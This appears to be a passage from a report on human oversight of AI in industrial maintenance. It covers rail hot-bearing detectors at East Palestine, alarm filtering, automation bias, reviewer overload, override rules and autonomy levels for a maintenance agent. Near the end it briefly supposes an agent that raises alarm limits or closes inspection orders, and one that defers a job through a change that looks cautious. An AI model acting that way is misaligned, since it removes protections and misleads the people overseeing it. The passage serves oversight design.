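Norfolk Southern uses hot bearing detectors, infrared sensors beside the track that measure the temperature of each wheel bearing as a train passes. A healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F warmer than the surrounding air. The 2024 accident report from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail safety regulator, lists the readings for the bearing that failed. Of the last 11 detectors, the first nine recorded between 21 and 44°F above the air temperature, and the table shows the readings from the last three.

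| Detector | Time | Distance from previous detector in table | Reading above air temperature | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:47 p.m. | – | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 8:13 p.m. | 11 miles | 103°F | Low-priority message to the monitoring desk |
| East Palestine | 8:52 p.m. | 19 miles | 253°F | Radio alarm to the crew, and message to the desk |

The train crew received an automatic radio alarm only if a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature. If it was 170 to 200°F above, the system sent a "warm" alert to the monitoring desk alone. It did the same if a bearing was 115°F hotter than the one on the other end of the axle, or if readings from several detectors showed a worrying trend or a sudden rise.

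At 103°F, the Salem reading was below both temperature limits. If the opposite bearing was healthy, the difference between the two was only about 80°F. The sudden rise still triggered alert code 953, for a single elevated temperature reading. The railway's procedure for this alert was to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre, with no deadline for any of these steps. The code that required an inspection was 853, for a bearing trending hot over several detectors.

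One analyst, working a 12-hour shift from home, was monitoring alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network that night. The analyst told the regulator that they were occupied with three of the highest-priority alerts on other trains and did not notice the 953 alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) adds that the analyst had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks, and that the railway's rules would have led to no action even if the analyst had seen the alert, because there was only one elevated reading. The written procedure did include talking to the crew but did not require anyone to stop the train.

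Staffing therefore explains why the analyst missed the alert, but probably not why the train kept moving. A second analyst following the same rules could have read the message at once and still let the train continue to the next detector, 19 miles away. The regulator believes the crew might have found the failing bearing if the 953 alert had required them to stop and inspect the train.

The reading was also a poor indicator of the bearing's condition. A security camera near the Salem detector filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed, while the detector recorded a temperature well below the alarm limit. Later tests showed that the detector was working as intended. *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the late warning to the difficulty of measuring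 the temperature inside a bearing, the railway's procedures, and the distance between detectors.

Placing detectors closer together would not have been enough by itself. If the temperature rose steadily after Salem, a detector 11 miles further on would have recorded about 187°F. Under the rules at the time, that reading would have sent another message to the same busy analyst but would not have triggered an automatic alarm for the crew.

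The crew could do almost nothing by the time they heard an alarm. The radio message went out at 8:53:19 p.m., 34 seconds after the detector recorded the hot bearing. The train's emergency brakes came on 64 seconds later as it derailed. The engineer was already slowing for a red signal. Locomotive recordings confirm that the crew were alert and responded appropriately, according to NTSB (2025).

By June 2024, Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty at the desk and was trying for three, according to the Los Angeles Times. In March 2023, the Association of American Railroads announced that the largest railways would stop and inspect trains when a bearing was more than 170°F above the air temperature, and would aim for an average of 15 miles between detectors on key routes. If we again assume a steady rise in temperature, a detector 15 miles after Salem would have recorded about 220°F and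 alerted the crew four miles before East Palestine. But the 170°F limit alone would still not stop a train with a reading of 103°F.

These measures are voluntary, and the Federal Railroad Administration stated in its 2024 report that it did not regulate trackside detectors. The derailment of another Norfolk Southern train at New Castle, Pennsylvania, in May 2023 showed the risk of leaving detectors to the railways. NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment* lists a miswired hot bearing detector, the crew's performance and the monitoring desk's procedures among the problems. The NTSB found no federal rules for testing, inspecting or maintaining the detectors, or for choosing their alarm settings.

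### Whether AI filtering helps

An AI filter could learn from past alarms which new ones are likely to matter. It could group alarms with the same cause, reorder alarms on the screen, or hide those it classifies as false. Grouping and reordering leave every alarm available to operators. Hiding alarms reduces the load most, but operators can't correct the filter's mistake if they don't know the alarm existed.

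For the detector with 9 real alerts and 50 false ones, a good filter might remove 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. Staff would then see about 14 alerts, of which 63% are real. If the filter removed the same share of false alerts but 30% of the real ones, staff would see about 11 alerts, of which 56% are real. The two filters would look almost equally good to staff, but the second would raise the number of missed failures from 1 in 10 to nearly 4 in 10.

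Overall accuracy is just as misleading. A filter that hid all 59 alerts would be correct on about 85% of them while missing every real alarm. The truck test by Singh and colleagues had the same problem, and correcting it meant sending about a third of all cases to technicians. There is a limit to how much a filter can reduce the workload while still letting the rare real alarms through.

At Toledo, the best clue to the source of the naphtha was an alarm that sounded 22 times in a minute. A filter trained on ordinary days might well have removed it, because an alarm that repeats so often looks like a nuisance caused by a reading near its limit. Grouping the repeats into one line beside the tower and drum levels would have been much safer, and would have given the operators a better chance of finding the source.

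The training data can make this worse. If engineers label the alarms that operators ignored as false, the software learns to repeat the operators' mistakes. Nobody acted on the high-flow alarm at Toledo, so the records would show it as needing no response unless someone corrected the label after the accident. The same problem arises when a tired maintenance team closes alerts without looking at the machine.

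At East Palestine, hiding false alarms could have helped only indirectly, by giving the analyst more time. The analyst was busy with three high-priority alerts, which a cautious filter would not have hidden. A system that raised the priority of the Salem alert would have been more useful. The Salem reading was more than twice as high as any of the nine before it, so even a simple comparison with the bearing's own history would have picked it out. The railway's software had already done so when it issued the 953 alert. Better detection would have made no difference unless the railway had also changed what someone had to do in response to the alert.

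If only 1 in 200 sudden rises leads to a failure, requiring a stop after every such alert would halt 199 trains unnecessarily to prevent one derailment. The bearing took about 40 minutes to fail after the Salem reading, which leaves room for a less disruptive rule. The analyst could have ten minutes to contact the crew and have them slow down. If the analyst did not respond, the system could alert the crew directly, so that a missed message would still lead to a cautious action.

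Before a company lets a filter hide alarms, it needs evidence of how many real alarms the filter would hide. To show with 95% confidence that the filter hides fewer than 5% of them, engineers have to test it on 59 real alarms and find that it hides none. At 9 real alarms every three months, the 1,000 machines would take about 20 months to produce 59, and a single mill with far fewer machines would need much longer. Old recordings can speed this up only if someone has confirmed what was wrong with each machine.

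For now, AI is better used to group and reorder alarms than to hide them, with the full list one click away. Alarms that protect people should not be filtered. If a company does let software hide some alarms, checking a random sample of them is a weak safeguard because so few are real. If 1 of 45 hidden alarms is real, a random check of 10 has only a 22% chance of finding it. The company should also search the hidden alarms after every breakdown to see whether the filter removed a warning about that machine.

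## Human approval and operator override

Suppose the mill's maintenance agent recommends postponing the pump's bearing job, and a planner has to approve the change. Approval protects the mill only if the planner would notice a bad recommendation and could stop it.

### What makes approval a real check

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in the loop but cannot exercise independent judgement in practice. Its remedy is to test what power reviewers actually have. For the planner, that means checking five conditions:

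- The planner has enough time to finish the review before the decision takes effect.
- Some of the evidence comes from outside the agent, such as the raw vibration signal or a technician's handheld reading.
- The planner is competent to interpret that evidence.
- The planner has the authority to refuse, and a refusal changes the schedule.
- The planner doesn't lose pay or standing for a cautious stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

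All five have to hold. A planner who has a whole day but only the agent's summary to read can check little more than whether the summary contradicts itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a similar account, in which an effective overseer needs causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowledge of what is going on in the mill), self-control (a clear enough head to act on that knowledge) and fitting intentions (the wish to do the job properly).

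Companies may give a reviewer responsibility without authority. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers who use AI in healthcare, finance and management. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions that software had made. A maintenance planner who signs for deferrals but is expected never to refuse one is in a similar position, and could be blamed when a bearing fails. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI give a company no credit for a reviewer who cannot overturn the output.

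### Whether there is time to decide

Someone has to receive the warning, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out. Approval is possible only if these steps can be finished before the machine fails. The table compares three faults, using illustrative times for the human steps.

| Fault | Time left | Notify | Diagnose | Decide | Act | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump bearing, found at the first four-weekly check | 8 weeks | 1 day | 3 days | 3 days | 6 weeks, mostly waiting for the part | 1 week |
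| Rail bearing, after a sudden rise in temperature | 40 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes, to reach the crew and stop the train | 20 minutes |
| Turbine overspeed, after the trip limit | About 1 second | 1 second | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 second | None: 8 seconds too late |

The pump leaves plenty of time for a careful review, but delivery of the part takes up most of it. If the mill keeps a spare bearing, the margin grows from one week to almost seven.

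The 40 minutes for the rail bearing is roughly how long the East Palestine bearing lasted after the Salem reading. An analyst could have reviewed that warning properly only if they had opened it within about 20 minutes. At the last detector, the emergency brakes came on 98 seconds after the hot reading, which left no time for human approval.

The figure for the turbine follows from its stored energy. When a turbine loses its electrical load, the steam keeps driving the rotor, which speeds up. Suppose the spinning rotor holds as much energy as the turbine produces in five seconds at full power. Energy rises with the square of speed, so running 10% too fast takes 21% more energy, which the steam supplies in 1.05 seconds. Running 20% too fast takes 44% more, or 2.2 seconds. If the trip limit is at 10% and the rotor may break up at 20%, the sensors, logic and steam valve have just over a second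 to shut off the steam. People can choose the limit and test the valve beforehand, but there isn't time for them to approve the trip.

A company should measure how long its own staff take to complete the human steps. *ATIM* (2026) models how long operators take to act in digital nuclear control rooms. It draws on an experiment in which students and experienced operators read a procedure and checked the matching values on a screen.

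The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A missing reply should never count as permission to keep equipment running. If the agent recommends deferring a job and the planner doesn't respond, the job should keep its original date. An unanswered warning about a train should go straight to the crew.

### Sixty recommendations in one shift

Suppose the agent produces 60 recommendations a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 15 hours, but the planner's shift lasts eight. A planner who did nothing else would finish 32 reviews and leave 28. If other duties take up half the shift, the planner can review the whole list only by spending an average of four minutes on each recommendation.

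The practitioners who spoke to O'Donncha and colleagues needed 20 to 30 minutes just to collect and compare one machine's records. At that rate, independently checking 60 recommendations would take at least 20 hours. A 15-minute review therefore has to rely on the software's own summary, which weakens the second condition.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human approval of each decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, adds that fluent output also leads to rubber-stamping. This is a particular risk with maintenance agents because an incorrect work order can be as well written as a correct one.

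The planner therefore needs fewer cases to review or more people to review them. Suppose six of the 60 recommendations would defer work on machines that could injure someone. The planner could spend 45 minutes on each of those and 15 minutes on each of ten others picked at random, which would take seven hours. The other 44 would get no review, so the mill has to decide whether to let the agent carry them out alone. If not, it should hire a second planner or make the agent produce fewer recommendations.

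### How often people accept wrong advice

Reviewers can miss mistakes even when they have enough time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

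Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because only half the cases had planted errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

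Other research finds smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. A 10% error rate, for example, would rise to 12.6%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Evidence of the bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job.

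Automation bias may therefore be weaker in real jobs than many experiments suggest. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts at a familiar task, and most of their ratings were still wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An experienced vibration analyst who can examine the raw signal will probably do better than a planner reading a text summary, though no one has measured by how much.

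AI advice can also improve accuracy on average and still be dangerous in the cases that matter most. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people who interpret X-rays and found that their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. On these figures, the advice improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students. A maintenance agent could easily exceed these thresholds and still mislead its reviewers about a pump that is about to fail.

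There is little direct evidence from maintenance. Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu (2024), in *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, asked 30 students to find faults in a model of a machine tool's door-sensor circuit. Half followed a fault tree, a fixed sequence of checks, and half saw a simulated AI's failure probabilities for each part. The fault-tree group took 477 seconds on average and made three unnecessary replacements, while the AI group took 563 seconds on average and made seven. The difference in replacements could be due to chance, and none of the students had relevant experience. The results don't support the idea that a list of probabilities makes people check more carefully.

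### Whether explanations help

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), in which factory workers inspected products for defects with help from an AI. Balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective products equal weight, was 88.6% for workers who saw only the AI's verdict and 96.3% for those who also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

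In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made participants more willing to agree with advice but no better at spotting errors. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% without explanations to 74.6% with them. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be chance.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies with 7,706 participants and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

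The factory result probably differs because the heatmap sent workers to a spot they could inspect. For the pump, the equivalent is a vibration spectrum with the suspicious peak marked beside the frequency expected from an outer-ring flaw. A fluent paragraph about bearing wear gives the planner nothing to check. A confidence percentage may not help much either, since *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that telling people how confident the software was did not improve how accurately they used its advice.

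Having people make their own judgement first may be more effective. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, report greater accuracy from combining independent judgements by people and AI than from letting people accept or reject the AI's advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their own first answer. They kept a correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, but they also kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed. Overall accuracy was not significantly different from showing the advice throughout.

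At the mill, an analyst could record a diagnosis before opening the agent's. This takes longer than reading a recommendation, so it makes sense only for decisions that could hurt someone.

Reviewers also need to learn how their past decisions turned out. A planner, for example, needs to hear what the technician found inside the pump. Across the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of the advice only when told whether their answers were correct. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

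General warnings are a weaker substitute. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their share of dark and light cells. On images where the AI's advice was wrong, people who received the advice made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working without AI. A warning reduced the 35% error rate only to 32%. It helped more in the next phase, where the error rate on such images was 15% among people who had been warned and 24% among those who had not.

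### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the difficult cases, but people need routine work to keep the skill that difficult cases require. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot handed control to the crew following faulty airspeed readings. The accident report listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

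An AI that only gives advice can also erode workers' skills. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) argues that workers who keep the decision but follow an agent's suggestions slowly lose their skills, and that the loss is largely invisible. If a mill's analysts read the agent's diagnosis every morning for three years, they may not discover how much they have forgotten until the server fails.

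Experiments on skill loss have had conflicting results. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 endoscopists' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI use and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and it can't show what happens after many years.

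The evidence on sudden takeover is more consistent. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided what to do. In both groups, the software dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. Students in both groups resolved fewer of them when they were busier or more tired than usual.

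This fits the main meta-analysis on the subject, by Onnasch and colleagues. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise it, more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Students in the air traffic experiment got regular practice at stepping in because the software missed one conflict in five, whereas operators get almost no practice with plant software that fails once a year.

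Guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly fly manually. The mill could similarly have analysts diagnose one machine in ten without the agent. Comparing their diagnoses and the agent's with what technicians find would also give error rates for the analysts and the agent.

### Stopping a machine and keeping it running

Overriding the system to stop a machine and overriding it to keep the machine running need different rules. An operator who wrongly stops the mill's pump loses some production, but one who wrongly keeps it running may injure someone and removes a protection that other people are counting on.

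| Power | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | The operator, or anyone beside it | None; reasons can wait until afterwards |
| Cancel a stop requested by the AI | The operator on shift | Ends after 12 hours; a second person must approve renewal |
| Defer a job that is due | The planner, plus a safety engineer if a failure could injure someone | Total delay counts from the original date |
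| Block a conventional trip in progress | Nobody | – |
| Bypass the trip for testing or repair | The shift supervisor and a safety engineer together | Fixed end time and substitute protection |
| Restart after a trip | The operator, once a technician has found the cause | The supervisor must also approve if the cause is unknown |

The maintenance agent may only recommend deferring maintenance or request a pump stop. It has no authority to keep the pump running.

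For a machine that is dangerous to stop, such as a pump cooling a hot process, the stop button should start the whole shutdown sequence, not just cut the motor. Workers can then press it without first judging whether stopping is safe.

Time limits on overrides matter because risk accumulates. If a pump bearing has a 4% chance of failing in any week, overriding the AI's stop request for 12 hours adds a risk of only about 0.3%. Renewing the override at every shift change amounts to repeatedly postponing the repair, so each renewal should show how long the pump has been running against the AI's advice.

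A second approval helps only if it is independent. Suppose one reviewer accepts 60% of wrong recommendations, as participants did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Two reviewers who examined the evidence separately would both accept 36% of them. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, the figure stays at 60%. Nobody should need a second approval to stop a machine, because finding another person takes time.

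The log of approvals and overrides should record the readings at the time, the agent's recommendation, the person's decision and reason, and what the technician later found. It should also record when the reviewer opened each case, because sixty approvals in 20 minutes would show that nobody was reviewing them. The agent should be able to add entries to this log but not change them.

A trip should stay in force until someone resets it, even if the readings return to normal. Otherwise a pump could restart while a technician has a hand inside it. Restarting without an inspection also counts as overriding the system in favour of running, because the fault that caused the trip may still be there. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* includes restoring service among the decisions that a person must approve beforehand, even in systems that otherwise run under looser supervision.

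### Bypasses

Technicians sometimes have to disable a trip to test or repair it. The trip cannot work while it is bypassed, so even a short bypass raises its average probability of failure on demand for the year. For the pump's trip, that probability is 0.0064 before counting bypasses. An eight-hour bypass once a year adds 8 / 8,760, or about 0.0009. A bypass that someone forgets for 30 days adds about 0.08, which makes the trip roughly 14 times as likely to fail on demand and moves it from the level 2 range to level 1. About 32 hours of bypass a year would be enough to move it out of level 2.

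Each bypass therefore needs a reason, an end time and a substitute. A technician with a handheld meter and a radio can stand in for the vibration trip on a slowly wearing bearing. Operators should shut down the turbine before anyone disables its overspeed trip, because nobody can stand in for it. The control room should display every active bypass, and the outgoing operator should go through the list with the incoming one. When a bypass ends, a technician has to test that the trip works again.

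An agent that raises an alarm limit, marks a sensor as faulty or closes an inspection order removes a layer of protection without touching the trip. Like an operator who shelves an alarm, as happened at Toledo, it leaves the next shift without a warning. The mill should therefore put these changes through the same procedure as a trip bypass.

### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority gives any worker the right to halt a dangerous-looking job without waiting for permission. People near a machine can notice what its sensors miss, such as a burning wheel bearing like the one at East Palestine.

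Technicians' right to refuse unsafe work has to cover orders from a maintenance agent as well. Suppose a technician arrives to open a pump, finds that the motor still has power, and refuses the job. The agent, which has a record only of an unfinished order, assigns it to the next crew. To prevent this, a refusal on safety grounds should lock the order until a named person has dealt with the reason for it.

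The right is worth little if using it costs people money. Suppose the mill takes 1,000 dollars from a supervisor's bonus for every needless stop and 3,000 dollars for every failure. Stopping the pump is then in the supervisor's financial interest only if the probability of failure is above 25%, although the mill's threshold is 10.5%. The bonus scheme therefore keeps every bearing running whose probability of failure falls between those two figures. The mill should judge a stop by what the supervisor knew at the time rather than by what the technician later finds inside the pump.

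*LAAF* lists a company's willingness to bear the cost of an override among the things no oversight mechanism can guarantee. Workers will learn how willing the mill is from how it treats the first person who stops a production line unnecessarily.

### Whether the operator should have the last word

Some people want an operator to be able to block any automatic action, because engineers write trip logic in advance and can't foresee everything. The trip on a tunnel fan can't detect a fire, and the trip at Hatch treated missing data as a falling water level. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues that people remain better at interpreting context, making value judgements and reframing a problem when events no longer fit the plan. Another argument is that it is hard to fairly hold operators responsible for a plant they cannot control.

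Those who want some trips to be impossible to override argue that people's judgement gets worse in an emergency. The same paper acknowledges that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and lead to more mistakes. Commercial pressure makes this worse. A production manager can press an operator to block a trip only if the operator has the power to block it. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, people kept the turbine running far above its limit.

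The strength of each side's case depends partly on how often the trip is wrong. Suppose the pump needs an emergency stop once in ten years, and an operator with time to check can tell necessary trips from needless ones 90% of the time. The failure rates below are for the pump's sensors, logic and breaker.

| Sensors | Can the operator block the trip? | Needless stops a year | Missed stops a year |
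|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| One | Yes | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Two out of three | No | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| Two out of three | Yes | 0.0005 | 0.011 |

With two-out-of-three voting, the power to block makes missed stops about 16 times more frequent. It also prevents 0.0045 needless stops a year, which saves 180 dollars at 40,000 dollars a stop. For the mill's pump, that is far too little to justify the extra missed stops.

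If a needless stop did as much harm as a missed one, letting operators block trips would be worthwhile with a single sensor, because it would cut the total number of harmful events from about 0.05 a year to 0.016. Using three sensors without the power to block would reduce the total further, to 0.006. Operators who often feel the need to block a trip usually have a reason to ask for better sensors.

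The AI makes 0.9 false stop requests a year and 0.1 real ones, so nine in ten are wrong. An operator who is right 90% of the time would save about 32,000 dollars a year by cancelling the requests they judged false, and the conventional trip would still be there to stop the machine if they cancelled a real one.

Operators should therefore be unable to override a trip when they have no time to judge it, or when stopping is safe in all the machine's operating conditions. The mill's pump meets the second test, and turbine overspeed meets both. Where a stop can itself kill people, as with the tunnel fan, the operator should make the final decision. Operators should also help engineers write the trip rules, so that their knowledge of unusual conditions can be used before an emergency.

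### Oversight by the organisation

A careful planner can't make up for an agent that produces 60 recommendations a day or a bonus that discourages stops, and only managers can change those. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar on human oversight, says that oversight can be spread over individuals, levels of management and separate organisations, and often has to be if it is to be effective. The paper counts oversight as effective if it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. That includes harm from people's own interventions, so a planner who refuses every recommendation is not a good overseer.

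At the mill, the planner could approve risky deferrals while a reliability engineer watches for unusual patterns, such as one pump's job being rescheduled three times. Senior managers would set the limits and review the results each month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layers of this kind because each has a weakness. Approval breaks down when there are too many decisions to check, monitoring depends on people staying alert, and a monthly review may find a harmful deferral only after the bearing has failed. For agents that carry out long tasks, the paper describes approving every action as impossible. A monthly review also needs a record of what the agent did rather than what it predicted.

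Reviewers who are overloaded or doubtful need a way to pass a case on. *LAAF* describes escalation pathways that specify the trigger, the person responsible and the response time. In the East Palestine case, one analyst was handling alerts from an entire railway, and a rule that sent any message unopened after ten minutes to a second desk could have helped.

The company also has to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes, which it can't tell from a low refusal rate alone. If the agent is wrong in 5% of 500 recommendations and the planner refuses none, 25 wrong ones have gone through. To test the planner, the mill could plant wrong recommendations in the queue, with a technical block to keep them from reaching a crew. If the planner catches 12 of 30 planted errors, the planner's true catch rate is probably between 25% and 60%.

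The right response to a result like that is to give each reviewer fewer cases, show better evidence on the screen or reduce the agent's authority. Disciplining the planner would mainly teach reviewers to look for planted cases. The result also matters to the agent's developers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that companies can use reviewers' responses to train the model further. If they do, each careless approval trains the next version of the agent to treat the bad recommendation as correct.

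## Which decisions to delegate, and on what evidence

A planner can properly review only some of the maintenance agent's 60 recommendations a day, so the mill has to decide which ones the agent may carry out alone. Published schemes for dividing authority between people and software help, but they lead to different decisions for maintenance.

### How the schemes divide authority

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts alone and ignores people. At level 5, the computer acts if a person approves its suggestion. At level 6, it acts unless a person objects within a limited time.

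The mill has already automated most of the data collection and analysis for its pump, but the planner still chooses the action. If the agent suggests postponing the bearing job while the planner is away, the date stays the same at level 5, but at level 6 the agent postpones the job once the time to object runs out.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* recommends human-on-the-loop oversight for predictive maintenance and steady operation in critical infrastructure, and human-in-the-loop oversight for high-consequence decisions. The choice also depends on how quickly someone has to respond and how much else needs their attention.

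*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do, each on a five-level scale. At the lowest level of permission, the agent does a single task when called. At the next three, it gives advice, acts under supervision, and pursues a goal within fixed limits. At the highest, it acts on delegated authority. The permission level cannot exceed the capability level, and a risk review can set it lower.

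Zheng and colleagues give the example of an assistant for oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. The assistant can plan and use tools well enough to act under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because physical actions in the field are largely irreversible and nobody can check its output against an independent reference. For example, a pump of the wrong size is hard to correct once it is down a well.

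Graduated autonomy also lets a company change the allowed level over time. At first, the agent needs approval for every consequential action, and the company relaxes this requirement as the agent proves reliable. Many developers of AI agents now favour this approach, partly because people who have to approve everything soon stop checking.

### Where they conflict over maintenance

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* would let a predictive maintenance system act under supervision. Zheng and colleagues list predictive maintenance among systems that can at most give advice. Some of this disagreement is about the term, which covers both forecasting a failure and changing the schedule in response. Schedule changes themselves range from adding a grease check to cancelling a bearing replacement. Each action therefore needs its own level of authority, because a single level for the whole system would be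 too strict for adding the check or too loose for cancelling the replacement.

The schemes also treat reversibility differently. Zheng and colleagues allow supervised action if a person approves it, someone can reverse it, or the company can limit the harm. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. This is the better view for maintenance, because a planner's approval does not make a failed bearing recoverable.

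Some decisions can also be reversed usefully only for a limited time. The mill's bearing repair takes seven of the eight weeks between detection and failure. The planner can reinstate a postponed repair at any time in those eight weeks, but must do so in the first week to prevent the failure.

Another ExxonMobil system, which finds and fills gaps in drilling-sensor data, has a similar weakness. The company lets it act under supervision partly because its repairs are reversible. But Zheng and colleagues also warn that an unsupervised repair job can corrupt the systems that use the data. A bad repair is therefore easy to undo only before those systems use the data.

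A machine sometimes has to be stopped before a person could approve it, as when a turbine will overspeed in about a second. Zheng and colleagues give control commands to a chemical process as an example of irreversible actions, and irreversibility would normally be a reason to require human approval. However, the considerations they list do not include how long a person has to respond.

The capability ceiling doesn't fit protective equipment either. The trip on the mill's pump compares one reading with a fixed limit, so it has almost no capability but full authority to stop the machine. Engineers give it that authority because they can predict and test what it will do. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system can have more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table lets the least capable systems act only when a person calls them.

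Safin and Balta propose a useful compromise in which agents that work with less human involvement are allowed to change less. An agent that watches machines around the clock with read-only access can work almost unsupervised, while one that can change authoritative records needs more human control. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch without measured values, so the mill can't use it to set exact limits on an agent's authority.

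### A table of decisions

The table applies these ideas to the mill's pump, which has a standby and is safe to stop. "Time available" is how long a person usually has before the decision must take effect.

| Decision | Reversibility | Worst outcome | Time available | Oversight and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order an inspection | Cancel until the crew opens the pump | The crew damages a healthy pump | Days | On the loop, with a weekly limit: errors are cheap, and the technician's findings reveal them |
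| Order a part | Cancel until dispatch, then return it at a cost | The wrong part arrives, and the crew notices only when the pump is open | Days | On the loop below a spending limit, in the loop above it |
| Move a date earlier | Move it back until work starts | A more urgent job loses its crew | Days | On the loop if no other job moves later; otherwise in the loop |
| Defer a task | Reinstate it, but only while there is time for the repair | The pump fails and injures someone | Days to weeks | In the loop: a bad deferral causes no alarm, and there is time for a review |
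| Derate | Restore the load in minutes | The process gets too little water | Minutes to hours | On the loop, within a range that engineers have tested |
| Stop | Restart, in minutes to days | The standby fails to start and the process loses its water | Seconds to hours | On the loop: the AI requests a stop and the operator can cancel it; the conventional trip needs nobody |
| Restart | Stop again, but an injury is permanent | The pump starts while a technician is working on it | Hours | In the loop, after an inspection: waiting is nearly always safe |

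Where stopping a machine is dangerous, as with a tunnel fan, the AI needs a person's approval to stop it. Derating may also need approval, since slowing a machine can bring it to a speed at which it vibrates more.

If the crew is fully booked, moving one machine's maintenance date earlier makes another machine wait, so the agent defers a job through a change that looks cautious. The scheduling software should check whether any other date moves back and, if one does, send the whole change to a planner.

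Ordering a part early makes other decisions easier to reverse. With a spare bearing in the storeroom, the planner has almost seven weeks instead of one to undo a bad deferral. This is a good reason to let the agent order cheap, commonly used parts before it gets authority over anything else.

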